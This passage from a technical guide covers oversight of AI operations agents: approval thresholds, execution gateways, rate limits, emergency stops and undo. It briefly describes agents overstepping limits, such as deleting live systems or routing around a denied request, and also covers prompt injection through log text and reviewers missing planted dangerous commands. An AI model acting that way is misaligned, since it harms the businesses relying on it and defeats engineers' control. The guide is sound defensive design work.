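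An operations agent adds another slow, independent actor to systems like these. If an agent as slow as Meta's Diviner could also make changes, it would have the delayed enactor's weakness, because an engineer or a script might have changed the system since the agent looked at it. The agent would need to repeat the important checks immediately before making a change. In the shop, it would confirm that the faulty release is still running before rolling it back.

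After a failure, engineers can correct conventional automation with more certainty than an AI agent, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. AWS could work out the exact sequence, switch off the planner and enactors worldwide, and correct the rule before switching them on again. But fixed rules don't make an outage easy to explain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that even AWS's detailed summary does not address why recovery took so long.

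### Telemetry that misleads

The failed health checks on working equipment were telemetry, and an agent reading them could reasonably have reached a wrong conclusion. An agent can also produce misleading evidence itself. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port. The connection did fail, and the agent could then treat that failure as a symptom of the incident. Its action log would accurately record the test and its result.

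Missing telemetry causes the opposite mistake. A service that has completely stopped writes no logs. Some agents in Cloud-OpsBench took the absence of logs to mean they had found nothing, when it was the most important clue available.

Outsiders can write misleading telemetry on purpose. Logs often include text that came from users, such as a search term or the name on an order, so someone could enter text that looks like an error message or an instruction to the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of using AI in production. Newer models resist it better. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks in most scenarios in Google's tests, but an agent that can change live systems needs stronger protection than that. A team should treat log text as evidence to check, never as instructions. Before the agent acts on a surprising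 log entry, it should find support in a source that users can't write to, such as the release history or the measured failure rate.

### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

The team can measure the result of a repair without relying on what the agent writes about it. Incident-Arena, the repair test described earlier, already does this, and its checks can be used in production with a few changes.

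| Check | In the shop, after a rollback | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent health measures | Send test orders through the checkout, and compare failures and response times with a normal day | Damage outside the checkout, and failures that return later |
| Comparison of the system before and after | List every version, setting and permission that differs; only the checkout version should | Whether the change caused the recovery |
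| A second look after a restart | Restart one copy of the checkout service and confirm that it still runs the old version and takes orders | Faults that need some other trigger |

Health measures are useful only if the agent can't influence them. Fu and colleagues give agents read-only access to metrics and logs, and stop the agent before the final measurement begins. Besides errors and speed, they also check for duplicate records, growing queues, or data that the system accepts but cannot read back, depending on the task. The shop needs checks like these because a checkout that charges customers twice may be fast and return no errors.

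Two of their rules are easy to copy. A repair counts as failed if a measurement is missing, so a broken monitoring system can't pass as a healthy service. They also test each check by confirming that it passes a known good repair and fails when nothing has been done. A check that passes without a repair can't show whether a repair worked, and it is better to learn this before an incident.

The before-and-after comparison requires a copy of the system's state saved just before the agent's first change. Other people and programs may also change things during an incident, so the team should check each difference against the trace kept by the software that makes the agent's changes. If the trace doesn't account for a difference, someone or something else caused it. In the DynamoDB outage, comparing the published addresses would have shown at once that the list had become empty, but not why.

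Restarting part of a live service to check a repair carries some risk, so a team can restart one copy at a time during a quiet hour. The check is worth doing because repairs that did not last were among the most common failures in Incident-Arena. When something other than a restart triggers the fault, such as a nightly maintenance job, the team has to wait until after the next run to check the repair again.

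Independent checks can also be wrong, as AWS's health checks were, so a team should be careful about letting a single check trigger large automatic changes. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

None of these checks establishes the cause. The rollback described at the start of this section would have passed all of them, because the payment company had recovered and the old version worked. To find out whether the release was at fault, a developer has to reinstall it on a test copy of the system, connect it to a working payment service and try a saved card. If the payment goes through, the agent's explanation is probably wrong, and the team should look at what else changed at that time.

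## Deciding which actions need human approval

Checks after a repair find a bad change only once it has reached customers. Requiring human approval can stop the change before then, but waiting for it prolongs the outage. The wait makes sense before deleting a database but very little sense before restarting a program, so a team has to decide for each action whether to require approval.

### When approval is worth the delay

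Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss that a wrong action would cause. Without a gate, the team expects to lose p × L each time the agent acts. With a gate, a reviewer catches a share r of the wrong actions, which cuts the expected loss to (1 − r) × p × L. In exchange, the team pays for w more minutes of outage at a cost of c per minute. Approval is worth the delay when

r × p × L > c × w

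Suppose, with illustrative values, that an outage costs the shop $1,000 a minute and approval adds 10 minutes, as in the earlier outage example. Each wait then costs $10,000. If one action in ten is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, review saves an average of 6% of L, the loss from a wrong action (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). Approval is therefore worth its cost when L exceeds about $167,000.

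The loss from needlessly restarting a stateless process is far below that threshold, because the process keeps no data of its own and the restart wastes only time. If the restart prolongs the outage by five minutes, L is $5,000. Waiting for approval would cost $10,000 and save an average of $300, so the agent can restart the process without asking. If wrongly deleting a database would cost $5 million, the same wait would save $300,000 on average, so the agent must ask first.

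A team that doesn't know what an outage costs can still use the method when a wrong action would only prolong the same outage, because the cost per minute appears on both sides and cancels out. Approval is worthwhile if the mistake would add more than w ÷ (r × p) minutes, which is 167 minutes here.

Waiting costs less when part of the service still works. In the checkout incident, 30% of orders failed, so a 10-minute wait would cost about $3,000 and the threshold would fall to $50,000. When nothing is down, the wait costs only the reviewer's time. If ten minutes of that time costs $20, approval would be worth requiring whenever a mistake could cost more than about $330. Kiro and the PocketOS agent were apparently not responding to outages when they deleted live systems, so asking first would have cost almost nothing.

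The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. If they reject 5% of correct actions, and each rejection adds 30 minutes to the outage, the threshold rises to about $189,000, which changes few decisions. The length of the wait matters more. At night, when the gate may add 30 minutes, the threshold is $500,000. Applied strictly, the formula would let an agent make some changes without approval at 3 a.m. that would need approval at noon. A team that dislikes this result can pay a reviewer to stay awake overnight.

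### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Few teams have measured r, although it can determine whether an action needs approval. If tired reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to $1 million, and an action that could lose $500,000 no longer justifies the wait. The action is as dangerous as before, but review prevents less of the loss. Letting the agent take that action alone would still cost $50,000 on average each time, so the team should improve the review or stop the agent from taking the action at all.

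Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It warns of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

A reviewer's approval rate does not show how many of an agent's mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects only those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every wrong one.

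The approval rate limits the share of mistakes reviewers can catch, because they catch a mistake only by rejecting the request. If one request in ten is wrong, reviewers who approve 93% of requests catch at most 70% of the mistakes, and reviewers who approve 97% catch at most 30%.

Measuring how often people catch mistakes requires planting some. A research vendor working for Anthropic gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers and, in each session, replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the shop's case, the threshold would be about $735,000 at a catch rate of 13.6% and $2 million at 5%.

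Engineers on call might do better than the testers, who were working in a study environment where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. An engineer knows the system, has to answer for it, and may also see fewer prompts. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and an operations agent's mistakes often look reasonable. An article from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a meeting in Bengaluru where senior engineers told stories of agents confidently fixing the wrong thing, and it warns that plausible errors get through review. For example, most reviewers would have approved the shop's rollback during the payment company's outage.

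Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the same planted commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every command, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

An automatic reviewer is less reliable when the agent is trying to do what the user asked. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

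In operations work, auto mode's reviewer also can't check whether the telemetry supports a rollback, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of the agent's queries. Anthropic leaves those results out so that hostile text in them can't influence the reviewer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who wore eye-tracking glasses while checking an agent's work, distinguishes between how careful people believed they were, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Only the last of these corresponds to r. An operations team can measure r for its own reviewers by adding harmless test requests with known mistakes to its approval queue. If reviewers catch 18 out of 30, the true rate is probably between 42% and 75%,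 which is a wide range but enough to rule out a catch rate of one in ten.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Unnecessary prompts make reviewers worse at handling the necessary ones, and the formula leaves this effect out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run an installation script can look routine even though the script could contain anything.

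*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, concludes that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the agent should be given more freedom.

Sorting actions by risk can reduce the number of approval prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes can't affect anything important. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It helps less during incidents, because a repair eventually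 has to reach the live system. But most of an agent's steps during an incident are queries, which need no approval, so an engineer may have only one or two decisions to make.

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the gap doesn't show that users catch more errors in plans. Still, a plan gives the reviewer more to judge. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts among the least informative formats.

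*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a command's arguments. For example, rolling back the shop's checkout service may be the right plan, but the command may name the wrong version.

The engineer should therefore see the plan and the exact change together. For a rollback, the request should show the current version, the version the agent wants to restore, and any security patches the rollback would remove. It should also link to the evidence and give the time needed to undo the change, since *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making recoverability visible in the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues for tying approval to the exact action under review, so an agent that changes the command after the engineer approves it needs to ask again.

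A refusal must be just as clear, and the engineer has to rule out the unwanted result as well as the specific command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward when a person denies a request. An agent denied permission to delete a table of old orders might empty the table instead.

### Where the calculation fails

The chance of a wrong action is hard to know. The best agent in Incident-Arena failed 41% of its trials, but many of those failures left the service unrepaired without doing new damage. UnderSpecBench showed that routine tasks can be riskier than that if the request is vague. Accuracy also depends on the incident. ResolveAI, which sells operations agents, says in a November 2026 announcement carried by Business News This Week that its customers report up to 95% accuracy in finding root causes. On hard incidents, a single investigation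 by the company's own model passed 38.8% of the time. These two figures measure different things, but they show that a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how an agent will do on the next incident.

The table gives the loss above which approval pays, assuming the same $10,000 wait.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
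| 1% | $1.7 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $167,000 | $1 million |
| 40% | $42,000 | $250,000 |

With good reviewers, the threshold ranges from $42,000 to $1.7 million depending on p. The restart and the database deletion fall outside that range, so the team can decide both without a good estimate of p. For actions in between, it is safer to start by requiring approval and collecting records, because the team needs evidence to drop the requirement and doesn't yet have it for a new agent.

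The formula can also mislead when losses are irreversible. It treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000, but a small company might survive only the second. Even with human approval, such an action may be too risky. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong database deletions, the other 40% go ahead, and the shop still expects to lose $200,000 per request. The formula only compares approval with no approval, so it leaves out making the deletion reversible or preventing the agent from doing it at all, which are often better options.

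The method can also fail when an agent repeats one mistake across many systems. Suppose a wrong restart costs $5,000, which is too little to require approval on its own. If the agent wrongly restarts 200 services for the same reason, the loss is $1 million. The team has to calculate L for the whole batch, including later repeats of the same action, and require approval above a certain number of actions.

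Different actions can combine in a similar way. Suppose the shop's agent may pause the backup job when the database is overloaded and may delete old backups when storage runs low. If it does both in the same week, the shop is left with no recent or old backups. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that action-by-action approval can't detect such combinations, and that reviewers can find them in a full log only if they are willing to piece the sequence together. Approval requests should therefore describe the state that the agent's earlier changes have produced.

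### Sorting actions by reversibility and blast radius

A team can't estimate L precisely for every command, but it can break the loss into parts:

L = cost of the harm per minute × minutes until someone notices and reverses it + anything nobody can restore

Blast radius largely determines how much a bad change costs per minute, while how long the problem lasts depends on how quickly someone notices it and how easily they can reverse it. A change that someone can undo in seconds may therefore still be expensive if it triggers no alert. This gives the following rules for the shop during an outage.

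| Action | If it is wrong | Blast radius | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | There is nothing to undo | Almost none | Not needed |
| Restart one copy of the checkout service | The copy recovers within minutes | One copy | Not needed |
| Roll back a checkout release from the past hour | Reinstalling it takes about ten minutes | The checkout | Needed only if the rollback would also remove a security patch or affect stored data |
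| Add checkout servers | Removing them takes minutes | The whole shop, through the shared database | Needed above a fixed number |
| Change a setting that several services share | Restoring it is quick once someone notices | Every service that uses it | Needed |
| Silence an alert | Later failures may go unnoticed | Everything the alert covers | Needed |
| Correct or refund many orders | Reversal is slow and upsets customers | The customers affected | Needed for the whole batch |
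| Delete an old release | Recovery may be impossible | Small, if the target is right | Needed, with the exact release named |
| Delete the live database or its backups | Recovery may be impossible | The whole shop | Not enough; people should do this themselves |

Software can check the conditions in the rules for rollbacks and extra servers, so most routine mitigations don't go to the reviewer. The rule for old releases requires approval because deleting the wrong one could leave the shop unable to roll back during its next outage. These deletions are rarely urgent, so waiting for approval does little harm.

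The same action can belong in a different row when conditions change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means sending no more traffic to one group of servers. Draining may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk at a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little room for the extra traffic. Google therefore reassesses each proposed action using the time of day, the remaining error budget, and any other incidents or releases in progress. A smaller team could get much of the benefit by requiring approval for every change during its busiest hours.

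A message to the engineer counts as approval only if the agent waits for a reply before acting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request that arrives after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Notification is enough for a restart.

### What organisations have chosen

Google's AI Operator needs human approval for critical operations but not for minor incidents. If the safety check on a proposed action finds unusual risk, the action goes to an engineer even if the agent could normally take it without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "critical" or "minor", so outsiders can't tell how much the agent does alone.

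The formula partly contradicts a rule based on incident severity, because waiting for approval does the least harm in a minor incident. Google's choice makes sense if small incidents mostly need small changes and if asking about all of them would exhaust the reviewers. But a small fault can lead an agent to make a very large change, as a credential mismatch did at PocketOS, so the rule would be much less safe without the check on each action.

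New Relic, which sells monitoring software, leaves more of the work to engineers. Its agent for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers, investigates a failure and writes code to fix it. Engineers then review the code and run it, DQ Channels reports. This suits a vendor that can't know how much harm a wrong change would do to each customer. But at night, even a restart has to wait for someone to wake up.

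At Snowflake, a person decides which of the pipeline agent's fixes go into production. Much of this work can wait for review. For example, the agent also looks for inefficient code, and a performance improvement can usually wait until morning. For routine IT support, by contrast, a person gets involved when the agent can't do something, according to Mike Blandina, Snowflake's chief information officer, in the company's *The work an AI agent can't do is your next design brief*. The two rules are compatible because a wrong answer to a support question usually harms one employee, while bad pipeline code can corrupt data for everyone who uses it.

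ResolveAI gives its agent the most freedom of the four. The agent investigates each page (the urgent alert that would normally wake an engineer), then closes it, applies a mitigation if the customer's policy allows it, or calls an engineer. Each customer therefore still has to write an action table. The company says the agent handles up to 80% of these alerts without involving a person, and a team at Salesforce reports more than 70% in a trial. These percentages don't show how often the agent changes production without approval, because closing a false alarm requires no change. But if the agent closes a real alert by mistake, nobody starts working on the outage, so closing alerts needs its own estimate of L.

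*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of developers covering 86 agent systems in production or pilot use across many industries. Of the 60 developers who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The team also interviewed the developers of 20 systems. In one, an operations agent made recommendations and engineers carried them out. In another, the agent could only read production data and write bug reports for engineers.

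These figures cover April to November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Many participants also came from the researchers' own professional networks. The number of steps is an imperfect guide to which actions need approval, since ten database queries need less supervision than one deletion. Still, Pan and colleagues found that developers chose these limits to make their systems reliable, and they suggest that human involvement may last as a design principle. The four operations products fit that pattern, although Google and ResolveAI now let their agents make some changes alone.

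### Legal limits

In some industries, regulation also affects which actions need approval. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems in a controlled way. It doesn't mention AI agents or require a person to approve each change separately, so a bank could plausibly approve a category of routine restarts in advance.

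DORA's detailed technical standards are stricter, requiring that whoever approves a change be independent of those who request it and carry it out. An agent that proposes, approves and makes its own change would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The standards also require firms to have procedures for assessing and approving urgent changes after they are made, so a bank's agent might be able to mitigate an outage first and get approval later. The bank would still need safeguards for the change itself, and its management would remain responsible.

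Official guidance for other organisations is similar to the table above. On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). It is for organisations that build or run AI agents, particularly in critical infrastructure and defence (Mondaq, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*). The agencies want human approval for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse. According to TechInformed, their examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deleting critical records.

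"System resets" could cover anything from restarting one process to shutting down a whole platform. A broad reading would require human approval for even the simplest mitigation an agent can make. The guidance is not binding, so a team can reasonably exempt restarts of single stateless processes and record why. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it. Such a deletion may cause no outage, so a team that measured loss only in minutes of downtime would miss it.

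Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines, where a wrong action can injure people. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published separate guidance on AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety and not to let language models make safety decisions. A person should approve those decisions even if waiting for approval means losing ten minutes of production.

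## Limiting what the agent can change

An approval rule works only if the agent can't make the change without approval. Suppose the shop tells its agent to ask before deleting anything, but gives it a password that lets it delete the live database. The rule is then only an instruction, much like the one the PocketOS agent had. To enforce the rule, the shop has to take the password away.

### An engineer's credentials or a gateway

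The quickest way to set up an operations agent is to run it under an engineer's account. The agent can then make any repair the engineer could, including ones nobody planned for, such as renewing the payment connection's expired certificate. It can also delete anything the engineer could, and the logs will record its changes under the engineer's name.

Instead of giving an agent a password for the live system, operators can use an execution gateway, which is software that checks each change the agent requests and makes only the changes that pass. The live system also has to refuse changes from anywhere else, or an agent that finds a password can bypass the gateway.

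Google built gateways like this, which it calls safe proxies, for its engineers before it had operations agents. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the name and shuts down a live one. Google estimates that the wider project to keep people from changing production directly could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

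*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) tested both designs with an agent on a demonstration social network. In one setup, the agent could run any command. In the others, it could request only seven actions: restart a service, drain its traffic, restore the traffic, cut off a failing dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of servers, or restore an earlier configuration. An action counted as harmful if it worsened errors or response times by more than 10% for over 30 seconds.

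| Setup | Harm in live tests | Harm in 100 simulated incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Any command | 90% of 30 incidents | 77% |
| Seven actions through a gateway | 0% of 30 incidents | 24% |
| The same, with a second model reviewing each plan | 0% of 50 incidents | 4% |

The difference in the live results is too large to be chance, but with zero harm in 30 incidents, the true rate of harm could still be up to 12%. The agent ran on GPT-4, and a current model would probably do less damage with unrestricted commands. The table also shows only harm, so a gateway that refused every request would score zero too.

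The gateway's checks took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the models to diagnose, plan and review. The main drawback of the gateway is that it prevents the agent from fixing some incidents. None of the seven actions renews a certificate, so the shop's agent would have to hand that incident to an engineer. A team can add actions, but it has to specify how to reverse each one and which resources other changes must not affect in the meantime.

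Better tools may not limit the damage by themselves. In a small pilot on computer networks, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) found that agents with higher-level tools were more reliable but caused collateral damage at the same rate. It attributes the limited damage to agents giving up when stuck and to the routers, which kept customers' networks separate whatever the agent did. This evidence is weak, with only 4 to 20 runs per condition, but the shop could apply the same idea by giving its checkout and product pages separate databases. A bad change to one database would then be less likely to stop both pages.

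### One request through Google's gateway

Google's gateway for agents is called Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues illustrate it with the earlier example of draining traffic from a cell of servers. Suppose a service runs in five cells, each able to handle 1,000 requests a second, and servers in one cell start to fail. AI Operator wants to drain that cell. The request goes through roughly these steps:

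1. **Choose a tool.** Actus gives the agent a filtered list of permitted mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent can't submit a script of its own.
2. **Make a concrete plan.** The agent states what it wants, and Actus fills in the details, including exactly which service and cell to drain.
3. **Do a dry run.** The traffic system works out what the plan would change without changing it.
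4. **Check spare capacity.** At 2,000 requests a second, the four remaining cells would get 500 each. At 4,400, they would get 1,100 each, and the drain would overload all of them.
5. **Check for an open incident and conflicting actions.** Actus confirms that the drain responds to a current incident and looks for other changes in progress.
6. **Score the risk.** The score depends on current conditions, such as the time of day.
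7. **Execute or ask.** Actus drains the cell if the agent may do so alone and the risk is low. Otherwise, it sends the request to an engineer.
8. **Verify the result.** Actus keeps querying the infrastructure until it knows whether the drain succeeded.

The list of tools protects production only if each tool is narrow. One example policy in Google's account of safe proxies lets administrators run any command in its cluster-management program once a senior group approves. If an agent had that tool, the approver would be the only protection against a bad command. A tool can also act on too many targets. If the shop's restart tool accepts name patterns, a request to restart "checkout*" may restart the checkout database along with the checkout service. Accepting only exact names avoids this, but restarting many services then takes more requests.

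A dry run catches misspelt names and shows when a command would change more objects than the agent intended. It usually can't predict how the system will behave under load. When the shop's agent added checkout servers and overloaded the database, a dry run would have listed the new servers but not shown the overload. Dry runs also take engineering work. Google requires every system that agents use to support them, so agents can't use a system without a dry-run mode until someone builds one.

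The capacity check can fail because its data is old. Suppose the gateway's five-minute-old traffic figure is 3,900 requests a second, or 975 for each remaining cell. Traffic has since risen to 4,200, so the drain passes the check and then overloads the other cells. A stale check also set off the DynamoDB outage, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains. Bindschaedler's gateway rechecks a request's stated conditions just before committing the change. A safety margin also helps. If the remaining cells may run at no more than 80% of capacity, the gateway refuses the drain when traffic is above 3,200 requests a second, even though the other cells could handle up to 4,000.

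Two actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. At 3,500 requests a second, draining one of five cells leaves each of the other four with 875. If two agents drain different cells at once, the remaining three get about 1,167 each. The check for conflicting actions is meant to prevent this, but it makes agents wait for each other and misses changes that bypass the gateway.

Requiring an open incident would probably have stopped the Kiro and PocketOS deletions, since neither agent seems to have been responding to an outage. The check is useless if an agent can open incidents itself. It also can't show that the change will help, since a drain based on a wrong diagnosis passes every check if there is enough capacity.

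Google does not report how many requests Actus refuses, sends to engineers or wrongly allows, so Actus's performance is harder to assess than its design.

### When the gateway is down

A gateway can fail in the same outage that the agent is supposed to fix. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, controls access to its systems with its own security products. When it had two global outages in late 2025, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, which reached few tools. Cloudflare then reviewed its dependence on those products and built backup access for 18 key services.

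Google runs several copies of its safe proxies and gives engineers break-glass access, which lets them bypass the proxies in an emergency and records what they do. An agent should not have this access, because it would then be free of its limits when a mistake would do the most damage. If the gateway is down, the agent can still investigate, but engineers have to make the changes. The drawback is that the agent may be unable to make repairs during some of the largest outages.

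Cloudflare makes the opposite choice for some customer traffic. If its bot filter has no usable configuration, it lets traffic through, because a website with weaker protection is better than one that doesn't load. But letting an agent's changes through unchecked could make an outage worse.

The gateway may also crash halfway through a change. Bindschaedler's gateway writes each completed step to a journal, which it uses after a restart to finish or reverse the change. But if it crashes after an action and before the journal entry, it may repeat the action. This does little harm when the action is restarting a service, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists duplicated irreversible actions as a known failure after restarts. The shop can prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment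 company ignore repeats.

### Identities, temporary permissions and rate limits

Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have its own identity, distinct from any engineer's. The team can then see in the logs which changes the agent made, and can cut off the agent without locking out an engineer. The main drawback is the work of creating and maintaining roles. A separate identity doesn't by itself limit what the agent can change, because a new account with an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as the administrator's.

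Google also grants agents permissions only on demand. For a rollback, the shop could give its agent 15 minutes of permission to change the checkout version. This limits the harm from old credentials such as the PocketOS token, which someone had created for a different job. Each grant adds a short delay and requires another system to work during the outage.

A permission can also expire too soon. If a rollback takes 20 minutes, the agent may lose access when half the servers are on each version, leaving it unable to finish or reverse the change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission to make a change include permission to reverse it. The permission to reverse the change therefore needs to last longer than the permission to make it.

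Rate limits reduce the damage from a mistake that the agent repeats. The most it can do before someone intervenes is roughly:

number of wrong changes = changes allowed per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

In the earlier example, an agent wrongly restarted 200 services at a cost of $5,000 each. If the agent is limited to one restart a minute and an engineer notices and stops it after 10 minutes, the loss is $50,000 instead of $1 million. But if all 200 services do need restarting, the limit means the agent takes more than three hours.

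A limit for each agent isn't enough, since 20 agents that each restart one service a minute can restart 200 services in 10 minutes. Google requires limits for each agent, and its gateway also enforces global limits. A limit on the number of changes can still allow a single very large one, such as a change to a setting that applies to every server. AWS's response to the October 2025 outage avoids this by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove. According to InfoQ (2025), AWS also planned to tighten the limit on incoming work in part of its cloud-server system as the queue grows.

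### The emergency stop

Google's engineers can use a control they call the Red Button to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. The last option is the mildest, because agents can still investigate and prepare changes for engineers to approve.

An emergency stop is useful when several agents are making an outage worse and nobody has time to work out which one is responsible. AWS engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they switched off automatic failover.

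The stop also halts useful repairs. If it pauses a drain halfway, some traffic still goes to the faulty cell, and an engineer has to decide whether to finish the drain or reverse it. The stop doesn't undo the agents' earlier changes. It works only on changes that go through the gateway, so an agent with an engineer's password would carry on. Someone also has to realise that the agents are the problem, which may take a while if their changes look like reasonable responses to the outage. The team should be able to use the stop when the main network or login system is down, and should test this before an incident.

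### Undo and retry in STRATUS

A gateway tries to stop bad changes before they happen. Stratus, the specialised operations agent from the SREGym tests, also reverses repairs that made the system worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure the state of the system with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × missed service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The operator chooses the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before each repair attempt, Stratus records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity has not increased, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

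Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression, meaning that after any completed attempt, severity is no higher than when Stratus first detected the failure. They prove it by showing that each attempt either ends at or below its starting severity or returns the system to its starting state, so severity can't rise from one attempt to the next.

This depends on three assumptions:

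- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands, so a bad one can't continue indefinitely.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system. In a real outage, engineers make changes, traffic rises and faults spread, so severity could be higher even after a perfect undo.

Even when the assumptions hold, the system can get worse during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before an undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values hidden because other agents don't see them, although customers would notice the effects.

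A single score can also hide harm. If alerts and missed targets have equal weight, an agent that silences three alerts but causes two missed targets lowers the severity score by one, so its changes stay. The score leaves out harm that appears an hour later. *POLAR* (2026) adds that Stratus doesn't set out the recovery path in advance, so people can audit a rollback only after it has run.

Chen and colleagues tested what undo contributes by removing it. They used GPT-4o on two older sets of repair problems.

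| Version of Stratus | Solved in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Average time in AIOpsLab | Solved in ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 1.2 min | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 20.4 min | 50% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 13.5 min | 50% |

In AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless Stratus first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Undo made no difference in ITBench, where restarting services was enough to clear the alerts in eight of the 18 problems. So undo seems to matter most when a failed attempt leaves damage that interferes with the next one.

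The AIOpsLab gain is six problems out of 13, and the 69.2% comes from the best of five settings for how random the model's output is. At the other four settings, Stratus with undo solved 33.3% to 56.4%, more than the version without undo. Retrying also takes time. If the service were completely down, an average of 13.5 minutes would use almost a third of a month's error budget at a 99.9% target.

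To make undo reliable, Stratus refuses any action it can't reverse or converts it into one it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. It also blocks commands that chain several operations together, because there are too many combinations to check. These rules prevent some disasters, but an engineer has to handle any repair that needs a forbidden command. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules may not catch every destructive action.

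### What undo can't restore

Changes to settings are the easiest to undo because the old value is still available. Undo works badly once something has left the system or been lost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it at a reasonable cost. Its examples are settled payments and data deleted without a backup.

| Change at the shop | What the agent can reverse | What remains |
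|---|---|---|
| Install an older checkout version | Reinstall the newer one | Orders that failed in between |
| Restart a service | Nothing | The loss of any data held only in memory |
| Delete order records | Restore them from a backup | The loss of orders since the backup |
| Email customers that their orders failed | Send a correction | Some customers have already ordered elsewhere |
| Refund the wrong customers | Ask them to pay again | Some won't |
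| Stop the checkout for 20 minutes | Start it again | Reservations that expired, on items other customers have since bought |

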